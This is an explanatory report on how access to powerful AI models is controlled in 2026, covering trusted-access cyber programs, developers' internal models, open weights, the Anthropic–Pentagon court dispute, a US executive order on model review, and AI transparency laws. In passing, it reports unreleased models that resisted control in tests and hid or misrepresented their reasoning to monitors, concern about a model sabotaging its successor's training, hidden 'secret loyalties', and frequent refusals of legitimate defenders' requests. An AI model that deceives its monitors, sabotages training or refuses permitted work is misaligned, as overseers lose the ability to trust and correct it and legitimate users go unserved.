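Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic wanted the organisations responsible for important software to repair it before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven other organisations as launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which competes with Anthropic. It also mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised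 up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose them by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is good evidence that trusted access helps defenders, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic said that checking and patching had become the bottleneck.

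Choosing partners by scale makes sense when there are few places, because one repair by a big supplier protects all its customers. But it leaves out organisations like a small hospital that wrote its own booking system. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. Its roughly 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of them.

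The less restricted model is often the same one the public uses, with fewer safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone in June, it gave a small group Mythos 5, the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the public loses little outside the subjects that Anthropic blocks.

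Since October 2026, security workers can apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools and exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
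| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Also background checks on staff, tighter security and proof of professional experience | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is quick but would have been too slow for Hugging Face's staff during the attack on their company.

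The checks for Red Team Access favour people whose employers have formal credentials. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work for a client. Independent researchers can't apply for that level, however skilled they are. Approved companies can't yet sell a product that lets customers send their own prompts to the less restricted model.

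Anthropic keeps considerable control over the people it approves. Most must let it store their requests and the model's answers so that it can look for misuse. It forbids extortion, election interference and several other activities at every level. If it sees a policy violation, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic's rules don't provide for an appeal to an outside body.

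OpenAI has a similar system. In May 2026 it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version of its public model, to vetted people who protect critical infrastructure. A person familiar with the model thought it was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). If so, Anthropic's lead lasted about a month. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the least restricted access went only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

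OpenAI followed this in August by releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber and expanding Daybreak, its program for defenders. Days earlier, it had delayed its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models had frequently refused requests from many defenders. Trusted access thus partly fixes a problem that the public restrictions create, but only for defenders who are granted it.

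Google was at first the least open about how it chose partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) points out that in July Google limited the model to governments and trusted partners without publishing its selection criteria. At the time, outsiders could not check whether Google was choosing the most important defenders or its best customers.

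In September the company launched a larger program called Fairwind, with more than 650 partners and a newer model. Flynn (2026) writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may let only their security teams use the model, must track that use, and may not share or resell access. Other Google Cloud customers can use the same repair software with publicly available models.

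Google also used a limited release for Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model. On September 30 it announced that it would withhold Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Trusted cyber defenders came first, with paying software developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan next in line, according to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Google opened the model to everyone on October 13, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

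Defenders therefore had a 13-day head start. That is long enough to search a program for flaws, but many organisations take longer to test and install fixes. The delay may have been more useful to Google, which could watch a small group use the model before millions of people did.

### The developer's exemption

None of these programs vets the developer. A company's own researchers can use a model that the company considers too dangerous for anyone else, often with fewer safeguards. Jeremy Howard has proposed that the leading developer stop using its best model for frontier research, which would end this exemption for that developer.

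The exemption matters more when the internal models are much stronger than the public ones. Mills (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have such models and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described to Axios models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

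The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The report is therefore better evidence that the debate exists than of how many employees share the worry. But outsiders can already see how powerful the unreleased models are. One of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. Anthropic alone decides who can use that model, although everyone can use the proof.

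Keeping such a model inside the company prevents strangers from misusing it, but the model can still do harm by itself. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for it, so withholding them from customers did not protect Hugging Face.

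*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, criticised developers' safety policies for concentrating on tests before public release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but a model can do damage while still in the laboratory if an employee misuses it, a thief copies it or it takes actions that nobody authorised. Toh (2026) also argues, in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, that safeguards have to cover risky uses out of public view.

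One way to limit the exemption is to allow developers to use only publicly released models in their research, as Brinton proposed in *If it's not safe for the public* on the same day as the Axios report. Brinton estimated that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. This supports the claim that a gap exists, but it is hard to tell from five index points what more the stronger models could do. Brinton argues that the gap hides progress from the public and makes the race between developers worse, but concedes that the rule would not slow development enough on its own.

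A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar proposal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a law that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes also requiring that the public has been able to use the new model for at least 90 days first.

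Patel's main argument is that building the next model is the most dangerous job anyone could give an AI system. He reasons that if a company's monitoring can't catch a model helping a stranger make a bioweapon, it can't be trusted to catch the model sabotaging the training of its successor. He also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because a company that wants to reach superintelligence first has less and less reason to release its models publicly. A public release takes months of work on classifiers, cloud services and legal questions, none of which speeds up research, and it may provoke people who fear for their jobs.

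The argument is strong if the danger comes from the model itself, but weaker if it comes from users. Releasing a model that does exactly what it is told would be reckless, because somebody would tell it to design a weapon, but a few hundred vetted researchers could use it fairly safely. Trusted access depends on the same distinction. However, a perfectly obedient model would also help its developer's chief executive seize power, so keeping it secret has its own risk.

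The proposals would also change developers' incentives. Howard's would give a company a reason to hide its best results so that nobody could identify it as the leader. Under Brinton's or Patel's, each week spent on safeguards before a release would delay the next model, so a company in a hurry might release too early, even though Patel says developers should still take the time to build safeguards.

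Patel would also accept a public version that refuses to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it for that during the 90 days. This would end most of the secrecy, because outsiders would learn a lot about the model's honesty and weaknesses, and governments would see what was coming. But the developer would still be exempt from the restriction, so it alone could use the model for AI research once the wait was over.

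### What open weights fix

Some researchers think publishing the weights is the only lasting answer. After Anthropic hid its limit on Fable 5, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that a technology this powerful will never settle under the control of one private company. He expects governments to want AI to be either under their own control or open, and he thinks open AI would be far safer. He wrote that people need AI systems "that we can trust, that we can modify, and that we can control".

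Open weights remove several powers that controllers have misused. A developer can't secretly weaken a copy that runs on someone else's computer, add an instruction about the developer's owner to it overnight, or cut off its user by suspending an account. A government can make a company withdraw a hosted model, as the United States did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but it can't retrieve every downloaded copy of an open-weight one. When commercial models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, an open-weight model analysed it without sending the company's stolen credentials to anyone else.

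Researchers can also examine an open-weight model much more closely. They needed to run R1 without DeepSeek's filters to show that the company had trained political censorship into the model, and the open weights let them do so. But nobody can understand a model just by reading its billions of weights, and publishing them doesn't reveal the training data, where Lamerton and Roger were able to detect a secret loyalty.

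Most people won't run the largest open models themselves because the hardware is expensive. They will use a hosting company, which can add its own system prompt and filters. These users are still subject to someone else's control, but open weights let many companies offer the same model, so a user who distrusts one company can switch to another. That is a check on the original developer, provided users have some reason to suspect the answers they are getting.

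### What nobody can take back

The first argument against open weights is that people can easily leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. When attackers run the model themselves, the developer also has no record of what they ask and no account to close. Anthropic couldn't have caught the criminals who used Claude Code to steal data if they had been running the model themselves.

A more serious problem is that a developer can't correct a mistake after people have downloaded the model. When researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could send every user's requests through a new classifier. People who want to misuse a downloaded model are the least likely to install an update. If, for example, a hosted service takes a month to close such a gap, while a downloaded model stays useful to attackers for two years, the same mistake exposes people to attack for 24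 times as long.

Supporters of open models answer that releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already free to download. Moonshot reasoned this way about Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the first developer to openly release a model with a dangerous ability makes the decision for everyone, including the countries and companies that would have waited.

How long developers of closed models can hold back an ability depends on how far open models trail theirs. The AI Security Institute put that lag at 6 to 10 months in 2025, and it has narrowed since. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Trusted access can therefore give defenders a head start of some months, but it can't keep the ability from attackers indefinitely.

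Safeguards that survive modification would ease the conflict, since a developer could then publish the weights without making dangerous capabilities available. Leaving biological material out of the training data has worked best so far. O'Brien and colleagues' small models resisted 300 million tokens of further training, but an attacker would need little computing power to do that much training.

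Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so for a model of 6.9 billion parameters the attack needs

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations.

A chip that manages 400 trillion useful calculations a second would finish in about nine hours, which costs less than $30 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Collecting the text is harder, because 300 million tokens is about 2,500 books and the attacker has to know which material matters. The method would probably stop an impatient novice, but a well-staffed laboratory could get past it. Moonshot found that it works less well for hacking.

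On this evidence, open weights are a good remedy where the controller is the greater danger, as with political information, ordinary research and most everyday work. They are a poor remedy where a model's abilities would let one person kill thousands, at least until safeguards can withstand a determined user. A developer can reduce the conflict between these two dangers by publishing older models once comparable help is freely available and defenders have had time to prepare. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, but here the release would depend on the state of the defences and not just on time passing.

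However, open weights do little about the developer's exemption. An open model that trails the best public ones is even further behind the models that developers use internally. It protects a user whose chatbot becomes slanted or unavailable, but it doesn't let the public see or influence what Anthropic or OpenAI is doing with a much stronger model.

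## What happened when the US government contested the developers' control?

If the public can't influence what developers do with their strongest models, an elected government might do so on the public's behalf. In 2026 the US government tried to take over two decisions that developers had been making themselves: what the military could do with Anthropic's models, and when the public could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The government wanted fewer restrictions on military use and more on public release, but in both cases it wanted officials to make the final decision.

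### The two limits that Anthropic kept

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Claude Gov's rules were looser than those for the public and allowed the military to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

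Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits were only terms in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude, so it might never have found out if the department had broken them. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

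In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its limits and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining limits but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar term into all its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24. According to an account that the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second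 as essential.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and Veterans Affairs began to cancel or suspend their use of Claude.

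On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should set limits on an army?

The government's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the country fights, because voters who oppose a war can remove the president but not the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports Trump's policies, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues that it can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

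Michael also worried that Anthropic might make Claude stop working during an operation. His memo cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a small news site, says press reports identified the operation as the January one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

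Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions, but gave a separate reason for each of its limits. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill someone. A developer is well placed to judge this because it trains and tests the model. The objection might not apply to a more reliable model.

Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. For example, an official may be allowed to read one person's public posts, and a model could read everyone's and compile a file on each person. This is a good argument for changing the law, though a developer has no special expertise in what the law should be. But Congress can take years to act, and until it does, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits on such surveillance.

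The department could have ended the disagreement by using another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. (In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that agreement "safety theater".) Anthropic's limits therefore let it veto only the use of Claude in military operations, not the operations themselves. The case went to court because the government did much more than change supplier.

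### Two courts and two definitions

On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. Michael had complained in a memo that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin also cited the government's own conduct as evidence that it didn't really fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential, Michael had kept negotiating, and in April officials had discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws.

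The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The order, quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), shows that the judges already believed Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. On September 25 the court ruled for the government by two votes to one.

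| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| The law | A 2010 law on buying sensitive military technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What makes them a risk | They might sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | They might "manipulate" a product so that it doesn't work, even with good motives |
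| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Its chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | The designation is unlawful | The designation stands |

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts applied laws that define a supply chain risk differently. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts disagreed about why the government had acted, but they were reviewing separate designations.

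The two courts also emphasised different facts about how developers control models. Judge Lin relied on the fact that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a copy of Claude after delivering it. The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both are right, because the military could protect itself from changes by never updating Claude, but it would soon have an outdated model.

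The department tests each new version before using it, and those tests would probably reveal a model that openly refused orders. Lamerton and Roger's experiments with secret loyalties suggest that the tests might miss a change the developer had hidden. But the government produced no evidence that Anthropic was planning such a change, and in California it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

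The D.C. Circuit's reasoning seems to apply to every developer, because all of them shape their models through training. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A defense secretary could use this reading against any developer that refuses his terms and leave alone those that accept them. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." She believed Congress had meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as saying that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

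On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to hear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

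Until then, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic may win too late to keep this business. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked move to other suppliers.

### An order that denied creating a licence

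The dispute over releasing new models began in April. The administration had promised to regulate AI lightly, but that month the hacking abilities of Mythos led it to start work on a way to review such models.

On June 2 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House says the order is meant to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country's lead in AI.

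*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay on the law and policy site Just Security, describes the procedure. Developers are expected to ask the government whether a model they are building counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides this with a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access to it for 30 days before giving it to any "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

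The process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days, and cutting this to 30 reportedly helped win the industry's support.

The security case for early access is good. The government runs systems that attackers want to break into, and it may know about threats that a developer doesn't. A month gives officials time to find out what a model can do and begin protecting the most important systems, but not to repair everything.

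If the test were published, attackers could learn which abilities to look for, and developers could train their models to pass it. But while it is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the agency treats two similar models alike.

The order also does not specify what happens after the 30 days. Just Security points out that it does not define "trusted partner", limit how long the partners can have exclusive access to a model or set terms for wider release. The 30 days are only a wait before the partners get access, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. In theory, the government and a developer could agree to keep a model within this small group indefinitely.

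### Two models withdrawn and another delayed

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5, which it had released to the public only three days earlier. Export controls limit what a company can supply to foreigners, and Anthropic presumably couldn't quickly exclude them from an online service used worldwide.

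The government lifted the controls around July 1. Fable 5 returned with the stricter cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic had trained in response to Amazon's researchers. If officials were worried about the researchers' technique, the case for withdrawing the whole model was fairly weak, because less capable models could find the same flaws and the withdrawal also took Fable from people who used it for history or cooking. The case is stronger if officials were worried about the model's other hacking abilities, which fewer models could match.

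The government next intervened with OpenAI, which had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. OpenAI announced that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. OpenAI had also told the government who those partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards a full release. On July 8, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light for a broad launch", according to an Axios report quoted by the think tank.

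OpenAI's announcement shows that the government knew which partners would get early access, but it doesn't show that officials chose the partners or rejected any of them. The order provides for officials and developers to choose partners together, so the government has a recognised role in the selection, even if it didn't use that role in this case.

OpenAI complied. It doesn't want such a process to become the default, but it is open to government testing. According to Just Security, the company published a policy paper on the day Trump signed the order, and an executive told *Politico* that it would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced AI. The executive added, "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." A company can consistently object to a private request made just before a launch and want a published legal duty, which would let it plan ahead and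 would bind its competitors too.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. The framework reportedly exempts open models. An exemption would leave users with alternatives whose release officials can't delay. But nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so the security case for testing it beforehand is at least as strong as for a closed model.

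Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished. It remained unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether developers could share their models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's article, so the two are not independent.

The secrecy makes later events hard to interpret. In the autumn, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to cyber defenders 13 days before releasing it to the public. It may have been using its own judgment, following the framework, or responding to a private request. People who wanted the model had no published rules to check Google's decision against.

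Congress has moved more slowly than the administration. According to the Center for American Progress, several senators have written to the administration for information about the framework. Lawmakers have also introduced two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the think tank describes as early attempts to address some of the problems. The center wants hearings and suggests that the next Congress hold them if this one won't. So far the administration has acted without explicit authority from Congress to approve new models.

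### Is the scheme voluntary?

The Center for American Progress argues that the government has created a "de facto licensing" system, in which developers need permission to release a model even though no law requires it. No single step amounts to a licence, but developers have seen officials take away one company's models and then ask another company to wait, so they can guess that officials might take away their models too if they refuse such a request.

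The order of events supports this view, but it doesn't prove that the government threatened OpenAI. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful with a model that was good at hacking. The think tank concedes that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It is worried because Trump's administration has a record of using federal power against opponents and was already fighting Anthropic in court.

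It gives examples of how officials could abuse the system. They could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. They could also demand political changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. The think tank doesn't claim that any of this has happened.

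Just Security is more worried about officials and developers helping each other. The leading companies have invested billions of dollars and want protection from competitors. Under the order, they can design the framework with the government and help decide who gets early access, while smaller companies struggle to catch up. The law firm A&O Shearman soon advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively" if they wanted to become trusted partners. The order mentions no other group that should help write the rules.

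The essay treats the order as a bargain between the government and the leading companies, and it accepts that the order may have no effect. But Altman was evidently unhappy about the delay to GPT-5.6, and Anthropic lost the use of its best public model for nearly three weeks. The leading companies don't control the scheme, though they may benefit from it in the long run.

| | What is documented | What critics fear |
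|---|---|---|
| Timing of releases | Export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request | Every strong model will need informal permission |
| Early access | The order gives officials a part in choosing partners, and OpenAI told them who its partners were | Officials will favour political allies or friendly companies |
| Political content | The "woke AI" order sets terms for models that agencies buy | Officials will secretly demand changes to public models before release |
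| Punishing critics | Judge Lin found unlawful retaliation in the Pentagon dispute | Officials will delay the models of companies that criticise them |
| Competition | The order has developers help to design the framework | The leading companies will use it to keep others out |

### A new controller without a new check

Pettit's objection to a doorkeeper applies whether the doorkeeper is a company or the state. Moving a decision from Anthropic to the government changes who can restrict a model, but it makes that power harder to misuse only if someone else can examine and overturn the decision. Elections provide some of this check, which is an advantage governments have over companies, but voters can hardly punish a decision they don't know about.

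The Pentagon dispute at least produced a formal decision that a court could review. Hegseth had to cite a law, the government had to submit its reasons, and Judge Lin could see that they amounted to a four-page memo. But her ruling came six months after agencies began to drop Claude, and the D.C. Circuit left the other designation in place.

Courts can review much less when the government controls a release. Export controls are formal decisions, but American law largely exempts them from the statute under which courts ordinarily review agency actions, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. With GPT-5.6, the government made only a request. OpenAI had little to gain from going to court over a 12-day delay, and its customers had no government order to challenge. An informal request can therefore restrict a model as effectively as an order while leaving a judge almost nothing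 to review.

The government also has its own interests as a user of these models. It wants to see the strongest ones before anyone else, and the Defense Department wants to use them for anything the law allows. If they got both, officials would have early access and few restrictions, as developers already do, while deciding how long everyone else must wait.

Before February, Anthropic and the Defense Department each had some power to limit the other. The company could refuse to supply Claude for mass surveillance, and the department could take its business elsewhere. If the government can also stop other contractors from buying from a company that refuses, fewer suppliers will refuse, and officials will face one less limit on what they do with AI.

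## What rules could keep the restrictions and bind those who set them?

Human rights law has a test for when a government may limit what people say or learn. It comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member countries. A limit has to meet three conditions:

1. A published law sets the limit, precisely enough that people know what it forbids and officials can't apply it however they like.
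2. The limit serves a legitimate aim. The treaty lists the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals.
3. The limit is necessary and proportionate. No milder measure would achieve the aim, and the harm it prevents justifies what it costs.

China's ban on content "harming the national image" fails the first condition because it is too vague, and the second because a country's image isn't on the list. The test is stricter than the two Ball and Hackemann propose, because a secret restriction always fails the first condition, even if its purpose is good.

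The treaty binds only governments that have ratified it. The United States has ratified it but declared that its courts can't apply it directly. China signed it in 1998 but never ratified it. Companies can't join. As Marciniak explains, the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law, but it doesn't give people a direct claim against a company for every business decision.

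A company can adopt the test voluntarily. The United Nations has asked companies to respect human rights since 2011, in principles that no court enforces. Legislatures can write parts of the test into ordinary law, as the EU has done for privacy. Requiring every company to follow the whole test would go too far, because a publisher's freedom to reject a book is part of free expression. The case for binding a developer grows stronger as its model becomes harder to replace.

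### Telling users that a limit acted

When a classifier or account rule changes an answer, the service can tell the user that this happened, which rule caused it and which model wrote the reply. A law requiring such notices would have prohibited Anthropic's secret weakening of Fable 5. The notice has to come from the software that made the change, because a chatbot may invent a reason when users ask it about a refusal.

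But developers can give notice only when software blocks or changes an answer. If a developer trains a model to play down a massacre, the model writes the slanted answer itself, so there is no intervention to report and no unslanted version to mention. Filters are also easier to catch. Ball and Hackemann recount how *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. A duty to announce filtering might therefore encourage a determined censor to rely more on training.

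### Publishing the rules and every change

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people are more likely to accept an AI system's power over them if they can see its rules and understand the reasons for them. Where nobody can explain each answer, Abiri suggests that developers publish stable principles about what the model will and won't do, keep a log of changes, and give their reasons in plain language.

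Publishing system prompts takes little effort. Users caught Grok's instruction to ignore criticism of Musk because they could read the prompt. A permanent log would also preserve an instruction that lasted only a weekend. However, a developer can publish a neutral prompt while telling the people who label its training data to penalise one side's opinions, so developers should also publish their rules for training.

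American law requires much less than this. The California Legislature's *SB 53* makes large developers write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish transparency reports, share risk assessments and report serious incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch".

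New York's RAISE Act initially differed more from California's law, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the state's public records law won't cover those reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state opened registration on November 10. A week later, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

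The EU's AI Act requires developers to tell regulators more. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | Status in December 2026 | What developers must do | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
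| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and model reports, and report serious incidents | The public sees the framework and model reports, and the state sees incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same, and large developers must also register | Much the same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, and large developers must also hire independent auditors | Much the same |
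| EU AI Act and its code | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 under the Act's timetable | Document training and testing, and manage the most serious risks | Mostly regulators, but the public gets a summary of the training data |

All three American laws focus on catastrophes. New York's defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A chatbot that hid a minister's bribes from every voter would fall outside that definition. None of the three laws requires a developer to publish its system prompts or tell users when it has weakened an answer. The European code comes a little closer to covering such a case, because it lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the strongest models must assess.

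Supporters see these laws as a first step. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Ziosi also wants California to build its capacity to check what companies report, without which the state would be relying on the companies' own accounts.

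### What an outside audit can find

Auditors can test a model for bias by comparing how it answers matched requests, as Betley and colleagues did to find Claude's bias towards Anthropic. They can do this without the company's help, but the method works best when they can guess what the bias is about.

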